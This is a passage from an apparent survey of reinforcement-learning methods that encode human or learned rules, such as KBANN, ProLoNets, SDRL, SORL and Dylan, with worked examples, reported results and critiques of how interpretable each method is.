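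KoGuN's mixture weights follow a schedule and are the same in every state, so they don't reveal when the agent relies on its rules. In Wolf and Musolesi's system, a neural network called the selector sets the weights for each state. Their DoorKey agents unlock the door at about the eleventh action, and around then the weight shifts from a ready-made unlocking skill towards a policy the agent learned. An observer can see from this which component controls the agent, but not why the selector switched.

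Fuzzy rules can also form the whole policy. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (Ishihara, 2026) does this for a simulated vehicle speed-control task. Each rule's support for an action is the product of the rule's weight, how well the situation matches its condition and how well the action matches its conclusion. The action's total support is the sum of these products over all rules. Since the policy has no neural network alongside the rules, anyone can calculate each rule's exact share in a decision. Qing and colleagues' claim would be much closer to the truth for a system like this.

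Even then, the words in the rules have to keep their meaning. Ishihara's method learns the shapes of the membership functions, and *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) warns that functions tuned in a similar way often overlap or become irregular until their labels no longer fit. In *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), Shankar, Louw and Cohen trained a fuzzy controller for CartPole with PPO, and all four runs reached the maximum score of 500. But a neural network first converts the four state variables into 127 unnamed features, and the fuzzy rules refer to those, so a person cannot understand their conditions as they would "the pole leans left".

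Researchers can also extract fuzzy rules from a trained network and measure how closely they match it. In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) trained a PPO agent on the continuous version of Lunar Lander and fitted 16 fuzzy rules to 5,000 of its decisions. The rules matched about 81% of the agent's actions, against 60% for a decision tree with up to 16 leaves. They are more complex than their summaries in words, such as correcting to the right when the lander drifts left at high altitude, because each rule computes its action as a weighted sum of all eight state variables.

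## Expert decision trees used to build the network

A designer can translate a person's rules into the initial weights of the network, so that the agent follows them from its first move and training then revises them. Override rules and fuzzy rules, by contrast, keep the written knowledge in a separate module. Translating rules into weights goes back to a 1990s system that accepted advice while it learned. The most developed version starts from a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, with an action at the end of every branch.

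### Advice compiled into weights

In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn by being told. According to the survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), later researchers divided advice-taking into five steps: receiving the advice, representing it internally, turning it into a usable form, adding it to what the agent knows and judging its value. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) applied these steps to a neural network trained by Q-learning. A person watching the agent play could type in suggestions at any time in a simple programming language.

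Nandivada (2000), in the lecture notes *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, gives an example rule from an earlier paper on the system. If an enemy is near in the west and an obstacle is near in the north, the agent should move east and then north. The KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks) algorithm translates such a rule into additional hidden units. Suppose a new unit has a weight of 10 on each of the two conditions and a threshold of 15. If both conditions are true, the weighted sum exceeds the threshold by 5, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) gives an activation of 0.99. If only one is true, the sum falls 5 short of the threshold and the activation is 0.01. The unit therefore works as an AND, and a positive connection from it to "move east" raises the Q-value of that action. For the second move, the network receives the unit's previous activation as an extra input.

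The rule is now part of the network, and Q-learning can change it like any other part. KBANN also adds weak connections from the new units to the rest of the network, so that training can add further conditions to the rule by strengthening them.

Maclin and Shavlik tested four pieces of advice in a game with enemies, obstacles and rewards to collect. The agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one piece of advice and trained for 2,000 more. Their average total reward was between 1.72 and 2.01, compared with 1.32 for agents that trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. The advice also changed the agents' behaviour as intended. Advice on eliminating enemies raised the average number captured from 0.15 to 0.44, and advice on what to do when surrounded lengthened survival from 32.7 to 46.2 actions. The final reward was about the same whether the advice came at the start, after 1,000 episodes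 or after 2,000. Bad advice did little lasting harm because further learning "washed out" its effect, although further learning can also alter good advice.

### How a ProLoNet works

Silva and Gombolay (2021), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to a whole policy. Their networks, called ProLoNets (propositional logic nets), take both their layout and their starting weights from a person's decision tree. Each question in the tree becomes a node with the value

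D = σ[ α( w·x − c ) ]

Here x is the list of numbers describing the state, w contains one weight for each number, c is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the node switches between no and yes. D lies between 0 and 1, and the network uses it as the probability that the answer is yes. Each leaf, or end of a branch, holds a list of weights, one per action.

Silva and Gombolay illustrate this with CartPole. An expert gives the instruction "if the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right". The cart's position is the first of four inputs and the centre is at 0, so w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and c = 0. The "yes" leaf is (1, 0), meaning left, and the "no" leaf is (0, 1), meaning right. In the state (2, 1, 0, 3) with α = 1, the node's value is σ(2) = 0.88. The output is 0.88 × (1, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 1) = (0.88, 0.12), so the agent moves left with probability 0.88.

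This result doesn't agree with the paper's general description, in which the weighted sum of the leaves passes through a final softmax. The softmax of (0.88, 0.12) is about (0.68, 0.32), so the agent would move left only 68% of the time. Even if the tree were completely certain, a softmax over these leaf weights would give the expert's choice a probability of 73% with two actions, 23% with ten and 6% with 44, the number in the paper's largest experiment. If the program did apply the softmax to such weights, the expert's tree had much less influence at the start than the worked example implies.

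The value of α also affects how often the agent follows the expert's instruction. With α = 1, a cart 0.5 units right of centre gives a node value of only 0.62, so the agent often doesn't follow it. With α = 10, the value is 0.99. Silva and Gombolay consider some uncertainty useful because it makes the agent explore, and they let training adjust α.

In a larger tree, the network multiplies the probabilities along each path. Suppose a tree for Flappy Bird checks whether the bird is low and, if so, whether it is falling fast, and leads to a flap only if both are true. With node values of 0.8 and 0.9, the agent reaches the "flap" leaf with probability 0.72. (KoGuN's fuzzy AND would take the smaller value, 0.8.) Every leaf in this soft tree contributes to every decision, whereas an ordinary tree sends each state down one path.

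### Adding nodes during training

A ProLoNet can grow during training, because a tree with three questions may be too small to express a good policy. The program keeps a second, deeper copy of the tree that replaces each leaf with a new node and two new leaves, all with random starting weights. The agent acts with the shallow copy, and training updates both after each game.

The program then compares the leaves by entropy, which measures how evenly a leaf spreads its weight over the actions. It replaces a shallow leaf if

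H(leaf) > H(new leaf 1) + H(new leaf 2) + ε

where ε is a small margin. In the paper's example, the shallow leaf is (0.5, 0.5), so it gives no guidance, while the deeper copy has learned the leaves (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Measured in bits, the entropies are 1 for the old leaf and 0.47 for each new one. The new leaves add up to 0.94, so the tree grows if ε is below 0.06. The deeper copy then gains another random level at that point.

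### Results with an expert's tree

One of the authors wrote the starting trees for CartPole, Lunar Lander and two tasks based on the strategy game StarCraft II, and PPO trained the agents. In the smaller StarCraft task, a few allied units search a map for enemies and attack them. The tree for this task had six questions and seven leaves. The larger task, with 193 inputs and 44 actions, was the full game against its built-in computer opponent.

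| Computer opponent | Wins before training | Wins after training |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | about 14% | 100% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% |

None of the other agents won a game even at the easiest level after 5,000 attempts. Two of them had access to the same expert knowledge. LOKI first imitated the expert's rules and then switched to reinforcement learning, and DJINN used the tree to lay out its network but had to learn the tree's questions from scratch. Their failure suggests that having the rules in the starting weights was decisive. The other agents also included the expert's original rules, followed exactly. If these rules also won no games, the soft version of the tree won more than a tenth of its games before any training while the crisp version won none, a difference Silva and Gombolay do not explain.

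In an ablation, Silva and Gombolay tested how good the expert's tree had to be by negating a random share of its weights, thresholds and leaf values before training. Negating the weight in the CartPole example would turn "right of centre" into "left of centre". The table shows average cumulative reward in thousands at nominal error rates of 5%, 10% and 15%.

| Starting point | CartPole | Lunar Lander | StarCraft II, smaller task |
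|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's tree, with growth | 449 | 86 | 8.9 |
| Expert's tree, without growth | 415 | 49 | 8.8 |
| 5% negated | 426 | 50 | 5.1 |
| 10% negated | 369 | 45 | 5.9 |
| 15% negated | 424 | 45 | 4.1 |
| Random weights | 401 | 55 | −1.3 |

In the StarCraft task, a 5% error rate reduced the reward by over 40%, though even the worst faulty tree did far better than a random start. In CartPole, a tree with 15% errors did slightly better than random weights. Silva and Gombolay take this as evidence that the method is robust to poor advice in simple tasks. However, a high score in such tasks doesn't show that the agent still follows its expert, since agents that started with faulty rules or none scored nearly as well. In Lunar Lander, the expert's tree helped only when combined with growth, and even that is uncertain because the best result has an error margin of ±33.

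### The wildfire study

Silva and Gombolay also asked whether people without special training could supply a useful tree. The task was to keep two drones close to two spreading fires on a 500-by-500-cell map. Fifteen people aged 21 to 29, mostly computer science students, saw the task, talked through a strategy and assembled a decision tree on a screen. They built it from ready-made questions, such as whether a fire was west of the drone, and the four directions of movement. The whole session took about 45 minutes.

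The score was the negative distance between drones and fires, so 0 would be perfect. The baseline was a ProLoNet with random starting weights.

| | Median before training | Median after training |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' trees | −23 | −7.9 |
| Random starting weights | −87 | −52 |

The participants' trees performed significantly better than the baseline both before training (p < 0.001) and after it (p = 0.011). The median tree performed better untrained than the baseline did after training. Training significantly improved the participants' agents, so the original trees were not finished solutions. The participants also had help, because the researchers had already chosen which questions about the situation were worth asking.

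The participants' scores varied widely after training, with the middle half spanning 29 points. Because no score can be above 0, about a quarter of these agents must have finished at −29 or worse, below the median for untrained trees.

The study measured the agents' scores but did not show the participants their trees again after training, which would have tested whether they could still recognise their own strategy.

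### What training does to the expert's tree

A ProLoNet is easy to read before training, when each node tests one quantity with a familiar name. During training, PPO can change every weight, threshold and leaf. For example, a node in an expert's CartPole tree might test whether the tip of the pole is moving right, with w = (0, 0, 0, 1) and c = 0. After training, it might have weights of 0.2 on the cart's position, 0.3 on its velocity, 1.5 on the pole's angle and 2 on the velocity of its tip, with a threshold of 0.4. The node would then test a weighted sum of four quantities in different units, and a person would need a calculator to apply it. Nodes added by growth are even harder to read, because they start from random numbers rather than a condition that someone had put into words.

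The expert's tree therefore reliably describes the agent only at the start of training. An earlier version of the work, *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describes the trained network as "outgrowing its original specification". Silva and Gombolay present this as an advantage and do not claim that the trained network is readable. They don't report how far training moved the network's questions from the expert's, although comparing the weights before and after would have been simple.

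Training can reverse the meaning of advice built into a network. In *Incorporating Advice into Neuroevolution of Adaptive Agents*, Yong, Stanley and colleagues (2006) used a variant of KBANN to give advice to simulated robots in a video game. The robots' networks evolved through random mutation and selection instead of gradient updates. The advice was to go around the right side of a wall to reach a flag, and it helped the robots learn faster. The researchers then moved the flag so that the robots had to pass the wall on the left. Robots without advice took over 200 generations longer to adapt than those with the now mistaken advice. The successful networks still used the units built from the advice, but mutations had changed "go right" to "go left", so the original advice no longer correctly explained what those units did.

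Yong and colleagues also gave each piece of advice a confidence level from 0 to 1. At 1, evolution left the advice units unchanged, while at lower levels it could mutate them. Protected units keep their meaning, but the network around them can still learn to counteract them. Networks with protected units adapted to the new flag position more slowly than those with a confidence of 0.5.

Researchers recognised early on that reading a trained network of this kind takes separate work. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) divides the process into three stages: inserting rules into a network, refining them by training, and extracting the refined rules. ProLoNets cover insertion and refinement.

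### Converting soft trees into ordinary ones

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) trained soft trees with the same kind of node but without an expert's starting tree, then extracted ordinary decision trees from them. At each node, they kept only the input with the largest weight and divided the threshold by that weight. At each leaf, they kept only the action with the highest value.

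In the CartPole node above, the largest weight is the 2 on the tip's velocity, so the converted question is "is the tip's velocity above 0.2?". This is readable again, but the result can differ from the soft node's. Suppose the cart is still and centred, the pole leans right by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and its tip is moving right at 0.1. The weighted sum is 1.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is above the soft node's threshold of 0.4. The converted node tests only the velocity, which is below 0.2, so the result is "no" even though the pole is falling.

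Silva and colleagues measured how much conversion reduced performance in four tasks. They also tested rule lists, which are trees where every "yes" leads straight to an action, and ordinary trees fitted to the decisions of the best trained agent. The figures are average rewards.

| Policy | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II, smaller task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
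| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree, converted | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Soft rule list, converted | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary tree fitted afterwards | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

The soft trees matched or beat the neural network in every environment, but they are not much easier to read. Conversion barely reduced the reward in CartPole and reduced it only a little in the wildfire task. In Lunar Lander, the reward fell from 97.9 to −88, which contradicts the paper's statement that the converted trees remain competitive with the best networks in both CartPole and Lunar Lander. In StarCraft, the converted rule list lost nearly all its reward. Still, every converted policy beat the tree fitted to imitate a trained agent, so training a soft tree and simplifying it was the better method.

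When a converted tree performs well, reading it can reveal weaknesses that the average reward does not. The best tree in the wildfire task never moves a drone south or east, because the agent learned to rely on the simulated fires always spreading from southeast to northwest. An engineer who saw this would know not to use the policy for a fire spreading south.

Silva and colleagues also found a reason to train such trees with policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, instead of Q-learning. They analysed a task with four states in a row, where the best policy has a single node with a threshold of 2.5. Under Q-learning, the updates to the threshold cancel out at five values, only one of which is correct, so training can get stuck at the others. Under the policy gradient, the updates cancel out only at about 2.47.

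*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids the conversion by introducing Decision Tree Policy Optimization, which improves an ordinary tree step by step during training. It performed about as well as VIPER, a method that fits a tree to a trained network. In 4 of 17 test environments, one of the tree methods did better than the neural networks.

### Can people follow the converted trees?

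Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for CartPole: a converted tree, a converted rule list and a neural network with its weights simplified to make the arithmetic manageable. For each policy, participants worked out by hand what the agent would do in five states, a direct test of simulatability, and then rated how understandable and usable the policy was. They rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the network (p < 0.0001) and worked through them significantly faster. When they saw the full network afterwards, participants consistently said they would have given up on it.

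Silva and colleagues report participants' ratings and times but not how many of their predictions were correct, so a quick but wrong prediction would have counted in the tree's favour. The policies came from CartPole, where the converted tree performs almost perfectly. Had the study used Lunar Lander, participants would have been reading a tree that performs far worse than the soft tree it was converted from.

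## A symbolic planner that chooses the subtasks

An expert's decision tree can lose its meaning when training changes the weights that encode it. A symbolic planner avoids this by keeping the written knowledge separate from the networks that learn to carry out the subtasks. *SDRL* (symbolic deep reinforcement learning) by Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) applied this design to a video game with screen images as input.

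### Planners that restrict or guide learning

Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016), in *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, used a planner to limit the actions an agent may try. Their method, DARLING, generates every plan up to a certain length, which in the experiments was 1.5 times that of the shortest plan. It discards plans with superfluous steps and merges the rest into a partial policy, a list of the actions allowed in each state. Reinforcement learning then chooses among those actions. DARLING restricts the agent much as a shield does, but to save time rather than for safety.

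In one test, the agent had to cross part of a 20-by-20 grid. The partial policy limited it to 53 of the 400 squares and 106 of 1,526 possible actions. Over the first five attempts, its average reward was about −100, compared with −2,250 for an agent that could take any action. In a simulated office building, an unrestricted learner had not completed the first of three test phases after 48 hours, while DARLING finished all three in about 14 hours. When an agent that only planned met a closed door, it made a new plan and tried the same door again, even though nobody in the simulation could open doors.

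The best policy may need an action that appears in none of the generated plans, in which case the restricted agent never finds that policy. Leonetti and colleagues accept this because, in large environments, an unrestricted agent would not find the best policy in a reasonable time anyway.

DARLING makes its plans before learning starts, and adds more only if the agent ends up somewhere they don't cover. *PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) alternates planning and learning. The agent carries out a plan and learns how much reward each step brings, and the planner uses these values to look for a better plan. In one test, the agent could push a door with a force between 0 and 60, but only forces from 20 to 39 opened it. The written knowledge included the rule that pushing opens the door, and the agent learned the force by trial and error. PEORL stores its values in tables, which is impractical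 for screen images. SDRL, by the same four researchers, replaces the tables for the subtasks with deep networks.

### Causal laws

The expert's knowledge in both systems takes the form of causal laws in an action language, a notation for describing how actions change the world. A property that can change, such as the agent's position, is called a fluent. In PEORL's door example, the agent stands at square (9,9) in front of the door, and the sign "∼" means "not":

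- "activate causes dooractive if pos(9,9), ∼dooractive" means that activating the door works from this square if the door is not yet active.
- "nonexecutable move(e) if pos(9,9), ∼dooropen" means that the agent cannot move east from here while the door is closed.
- "inertial dooropen" means that the door stays open or closed until something changes it. Without such laws, the expert would have to list everything that each action leaves unchanged.

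A program translates the laws into answer set programming, and a solver searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. From the square (9,8), the plan is to move east, activate the door, push it and move east again. Like the Flappy Bird rules, the printed law for pushing contains an obvious slip. It requires the agent to be at (9,10), behind the door, but in the printed plan the agent pushes from (9,9).

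SDRL adds a fluent called quality, which measures how good a plan is. A causal law states that each subtask increases the quality by ρ, the subtask's estimated value. By default, ρ is very large, so the planner favours subtasks the agent has not tried.

Lyu and colleagues assume that an expert can easily describe a task in rough outline, even if the description is somewhat inaccurate. They note that a taxi simulation and an adventure game need similar laws, since both involve moving between places, picking something up and using it. They also assume that computer vision can determine from an image which fluents are true, which amounts to assuming that the symbol grounding problem is solved.

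### One pass through the loop

SDRL has three components: the planner, a set of controllers that learn the subtasks, and a meta-controller that scores them. Lyu and colleagues tested it on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game. The player's character starts on a platform in the middle of the room, has to climb down ladders to fetch a key, and must then return and open a door. One pass through the loop could go as follows:

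1. The planner searches for a plan with a quality above 0. It might return: middle platform to lower right ladder, lower right ladder to lower left ladder, lower left ladder to key.
2. Each step becomes a subtask with a starting condition and an end condition, both stated in fluents. A controller, which is a DQN, practises the subtask. It receives 1 point for reaching the end condition and −1 for losing a life.
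3. The program calculates the share of the last 100 episodes in which the controller completed the subtask. If this success rate is below 0.9, the subtask's score is −100. Otherwise, the score is the reward that the game gave for it.
4. The meta-controller uses the scores to update ρ for every subtask in the plan.
5. The program adds up the new values to get the plan's quality, and the planner's next goal is to find a plan with a higher quality than this one. If there is none, the loop ends.

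The meta-controller uses R-learning, a relative of Q-learning that maximises average reward and does not discount later rewards. It keeps two estimates for each subtask g in each symbolic state s:

R(s, g) ← (1 − α) R(s, g) + α [ rₑ − ρ(s, g) + V(s′) ]

ρ(s, g) ← (1 − β) ρ(s, g) + β [ rₑ + V(s′) − V(s) ]

rₑ is the subtask's score, s′ is the symbolic state after it, V(s) is the highest R among the subtasks available in s, and α and β are learning rates. R measures the value of choosing the subtask, including what can follow it, and ρ measures what this one step contributes.

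In Montezuma's Revenge, fetching the key earns 100 points and opening the door earns 300. A subtask that earns no points scores −10 once the controller has mastered it, which favours short plans. (As printed, the −10 applies to every mastered subtask, but the planner would then have no reason to fetch the key.) If ρ equalled these scores, the three-step plan for the key would have a quality of −10 − 10 + 100 = 80, and the planner would then look for a plan with a quality above 80. The full plan takes seven subtasks, five of which earn no points, so its quality would be 400 − 50 = 350.

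With the threshold of 0.9, a subtask whose controller has only just started training gets the same −100 as one that no controller will ever learn, so the planner may drop it too early. Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, kept the threshold in a later system but used two penalties, a small one for a subtask still in training and a much larger one for a subtask that has failed after many attempts.

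### What the optimality theorem assumes

Lyu and colleagues prove that if R-learning converges, the loop ends exactly when an optimal plan exists, and that it then returns such a plan. Convergence means that the updates no longer change the estimates, so that for every subtask

ρ(s, g) = rₑ + V(s′) − V(s)

When the program adds these values along a plan, V of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The plan's quality is then its total score plus V of its last state minus V of its first. All plans start in the same state, so V of the first state does not affect their ranking. If V is also the same for every plan's last state, the plan with the highest quality has the highest total score.

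This argument depends on several conditions, mainly convergence. The PEORL paper, by the same four researchers, describes it as an open question whether R-learning with options (subtasks with learned policies) converges to the optimum. Convergence is harder to establish for SDRL because the scores keep changing while the controllers train.

There must also be no loop of subtasks with a positive total score. Otherwise the agent could keep raising its score by repeating the loop, and no plan would be the best. The proof also assumes that each plan ends in a state with no subtasks left to choose. A plan that stops at the key violates this assumption because the agent could still go to the door.

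Even if all the conditions hold, the plan is optimal only among those that the expert's laws can express, and only given the scores that the controllers achieved. If a DQN fails to learn a useful shortcut, the plan that counts as optimal will leave it out. The theorem also does not cover how well a controller moves within a subtask.

### A taxi that stops delivering

The first experiment used Taxi, a standard test in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The taxi loses 1 point for each move and 10 for an improper pick-up or drop-off. Lyu and colleagues added a coupon worth 10 points, which the taxi can collect once. The reward for delivering the passenger started at 50 and fell by 5 after every 2,000 episodes, reaching 5 in the last of ten tasks.

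In the first seven tasks, the best policy is to collect the coupon and then deliver the passenger. From the eighth task onwards, a delivery earns 15 points or less and the extra moves lose more than that, so the best policy is to collect only the coupon. SDRL switched to this policy, but PEORL did not, because its goal included a fixed condition that the passenger must reach the destination. A third method, which reuses earlier learning when rewards change, delivered the passenger in every task and never collected the coupon.

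An agent with a fixed goal can still improve its plans. In an earlier Taxi test by Yang and colleagues, a delivery earned 30 points instead of 20 if the taxi had passed through a certain square. PEORL discovered this bonus, while an agent that only planned kept to its shortest route and missed it. But PEORL could only consider plans that ended with a delivery.

SDRL's flexibility made it slower than PEORL on the first task. Its goal did not include the passenger, so it had to find the delivery reward by exploring. It is also debatable whether SDRL's switch to leaving the passenger behind was an improvement. The switch was correct according to the points, but a taxi company that had set the reward carelessly would have preferred PEORL, whose written goal would have kept the taxi delivering. The expert's laws did not include an instruction to ignore the passenger, which is relevant to the objection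 that the designer must already know the solution.

### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Opening the door in this room takes more than 200 individual actions, and the game gives no points until the player reaches the key. A plain DQN often scores 0. Lyu and colleagues wrote causal laws for six locations: the middle platform, the right door, the lower right ladder, the lower left ladder, the key and a spot to the left of a skull that guards the floor. They also wrote programs that recognise the character, the skull, the ladders and the platforms on the screen.

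The laws produced 13 subtasks, and the final plan used seven. The character goes from the middle platform to the lower right ladder, the lower left ladder and the key, then back the same way to the platform, and finally to the door. The success rates explain what happened to the other six:

| Subtask | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Lower right ladder to the left of the skull | Reached a success rate of 0.9, then fell back to 0 |
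| Left of the skull to the key | Learned, but not part of the best plan |
| Middle platform to the door without the key | Learned, but not part of the best plan |
| Lower right ladder directly to the key | Too difficult |
| Key directly to the lower right ladder | Too difficult |
| Lower right ladder directly to the door with the key | Too difficult |

The last three each cover a longer distance. In effect, SDRL learned by trial and error how finely it had to divide the task, within the choices the expert had provided.

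Over ten runs, SDRL found the plan for the key after about 0.5 million samples (steps of experience) and reached the full 400 points at about 1.5 million. The baseline was hDQN, a hierarchical version of DQN in which one network picks a target object and another learns to reach it. It still did not reliably score 400 after about 2.5 million samples.

SDRL as a whole outperformed hDQN, but the comparison does not isolate the planner's contribution. SDRL's subtasks specify a starting state and an end state, while hDQN's specify only a target object. Lyu and colleagues think this made SDRL's subtasks easier to learn and partly explains why its results varied less. An hDQN with the same 13 subtasks would have been a closer comparison.

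### What a person can read

A person can read SDRL's causal laws, its current plan, and the estimated value and success rate of every subtask. The plan shows, for example, that the character climbs down the ladder to reach the key, which it needs to open the door. A person can also see that the planner dropped a subtask because the subtask's controller kept failing. Training changes the values and success rates but not the causal laws, so the laws keep the meaning the expert gave them, unlike the questions in a ProLoNet.

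How the agent carries out a subtask remains hidden. For example, a DQN decides when the character should jump to get past the skull between the lower right and lower left ladders. With the usual Atari input, a network of the size that SDRL uses has about 1.7 million weights. A reader can therefore follow the seven choices in the plan, but not how the DQNs choose the more than 200 actions that carry them out.

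Lyu and colleagues claim interpretability only at the level of subtasks. They write that "interpretability is a qualitative metric" and illustrate it with graphs of the learning process. They did not test whether people understood the agent better, which they could have done by showing participants the laws and values and asking them to predict the next subtask. This prediction is easy once the plan is fixed, but much harder during training, because a person would have to compare the total values of many possible plans.

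The readable plan also depends on symbol grounding. SDRL can use an overlap between the character and the key in the image as the test for whether the character has picked up the key, and an error in this test would make the plan misleading.

### Learning the action model

An action model states the preconditions and effects of an action. In SDRL, the expert supplies these in the causal laws. *Creativity of AI*, by Jin, Ma and colleagues, presents SORL, in which the agent learns them from experience. People still choose a list of propositions, such as "the character is at the left ladder" and "the key is still there", and supply a function that determines from the screen which ones are true.

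At first, SORL acts at random until one of the propositions changes. It then compares the situations before and after. Everything that was true before becomes a precondition, everything that was false becomes a condition that must be false, and the differences become the effects. If the character was at the left ladder with the key in place, and afterwards the key was gone and the score had risen by 100, SORL records:

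- Preconditions: at the left ladder, the key exists
- Effects: the key no longer exists, quality rises by 100

A planner combines these records into plans and, as in SDRL, each new plan must earn more reward than the last. Subtasks with the same effects share one controller, so the controller that learned to walk to the door without the key needs only a little more training to do it with the key.

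In a longer paper also titled *Creativity of AI*, Zhuo, Deng and colleagues (2021) report that SORL reached 400 points in the first room after 0.7 million samples, while SDRL and a hierarchical baseline needed more than 1.5 million. SORL was slower to fetch the key, which took it over 0.3 million samples. It trains subtasks in the order it happens to find them, and the first ones were near the starting point rather than on the way to the key.

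The learned models are readable but less general than an expert's laws. Because SORL treats everything that was true as a precondition, it has separate models for walking from the right ladder to the middle with and without the key, whereas SDRL's expert covered both with one subtask. SORL's 11 models are closer to a list of observed events than to an explanation of how the room works. The models have names such as "act5", and the researchers added descriptions in words. In the longer paper, one table describes "act1" as walking to the right door, but another lists its effect as reaching the right ladder.

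To get more general models, Xu and Fekri use inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that fit positive examples and exclude negative ones. These rules can contain variables, so one rule can apply to a key of any colour. Xu and Fekri report that their method is about 30% to 40% more data-efficient than previous methods. The agent still gets the truth values of statements from the environment.

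A language model can supply the missing names. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) builds on SORL and tests its system on Montezuma's Revenge and on Office World, where an agent delivers coffee and mail. When a subtask changes the state from "has coffee" to "delivered coffee", the language model labels it "act(coffee, office)". If a subtask in a new task gets a label already in the library, the agent can reuse the stored controller. The label is easier to understand than "act5", but it describes only the result. The prompt lists the permitted start and end points, so people still choose the vocabulary.

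Some researchers let the agent develop the symbols as well. In *Option Discovery for Autonomous Generation of Symbolic Knowledge* (Sartor, Oddi and colleagues, 2022), an agent explored a treasure-hunting game without a goal, discovered its own skills and turned them into a symbolic planning model, which it could then use to plan for goals it received later. The agent in *Autonomous Option Invention for Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Nayyar and Srivastava, 2025) keeps inventing skills with symbolic descriptions and reuses them in new problems. This reduces the expert's work further, but it also removes a reason to expect readable plans. A plan in SDRL is easy to follow because a person chose words such as "key" and "ladder" before training. If an agent forms its own symbols, someone has to find out what they refer to.

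### Differentiable planning

A conventional planner follows a fixed search procedure, which can suit one task and fail on another. Suppose an agent wants to reach C and can move from A to B, from B back to A, and from B to C. A depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes, may alternate between A and B forever if it always tries the first option in alphabetical order. A breadth-first search, which tries shorter paths before longer ones, avoids the loop but may examine many paths.

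*Learning from Less* (Ye, Arenz and Kersting, 2025) addresses this with Dylan, a differentiable symbolic planner. Its output changes smoothly with its weights, so gradient descent can train it like a neural network. As in fuzzy rules, facts have truth values between 0 and 1, but the planner multiplies the values of a rule's conditions instead of taking the smallest. Each planning rule also has a learned weight. Ye and colleagues trained these weights on one task that suits depth-first search and one that suits breadth-first search, and Dylan learned to adapt its strategy to each.

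GPT-4o, a language model, drafted the rules about the environment, and people checked and corrected them. Dylan can use these rules in two ways, which differ in how much of the agent's behaviour a person can read afterwards.

In the first, Dylan provides extra rewards while another method trains the agent. Each time the agent completes the next step of the plan, it gets a bonus of λ minus the share of the allowed time it has used. With λ = 1, an agent that picks up the key after a quarter of the time receives 0.75. On a 16-by-16 version of DoorKey, PPO converged only with the bonuses. After training, however, the network acts without the planner and is as hard to interpret as any other PPO agent.

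In the second, Dylan chains together skills the agent has already learned, and the plan stays visible while the agent acts. Ye and colleagues compared this with PPO and A2C, another policy-training method, on four tasks in a grid with a red door and a blue door. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | A2C | PPO | Dylan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 59.2 | 63.8 | 100 |
| Reach the red door | 50.2 | 53.2 | 100 |
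| Reach the goal | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Reach the goal without entering the trap behind the blue door | 41.2 | 42 | 98.2 |

The PPO and A2C agents had trained only to reach the goal, so their low scores on the other tasks are expected. The results show that a planner can recombine skills for a new task without retraining, but they don't show that it would beat a network trained for that task. Dylan also received the symbolic state directly from the environment, whereas SDRL had to extract it from the screen.

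## Rules learned from experience instead of written by experts

A program can also extract rules from what an agent has learned, so no expert has to write them. The rules can then guide training on a harder task or correct the policy they came from. SR-DQN (SR for symbolic reasoning), by Veronese and colleagues, uses rules from easy versions of a task to train a DQN on harder versions.

### Where the rules come from

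Veronese and colleagues took the rules for SR-DQN, which does not learn rules itself, from two earlier systems. They tested the rules in two grid worlds. In their version of DoorKey, the agent must find the key that matches the door's colour. In OfficeWorld, it carries coffee and mail to an office or visits rooms in a set order, and stepping on a decoration ends the game.

Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, learned the DoorKey rules with a system called DERRL. For each action, a neural network gives every available condition a probability of belonging to the rule. If a rule contains two conditions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, its value is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 when both are true and 0 when either is false. A softmax turns the rules' values into action probabilities, and the reward trains the network. After training, the rules stay fixed and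 make up the whole policy:

- Pick up a key if it has the same colour as a door and you are carrying nothing.
- Open a locked door if you are carrying a key of the same colour.
- Go to the goal if the door is unlocked.

In the training task, these rules scored 0.80, while an ordinary neural network scored 0.90. With extra keys and doors, the rules scored 0.78 and the network scored 0.20.

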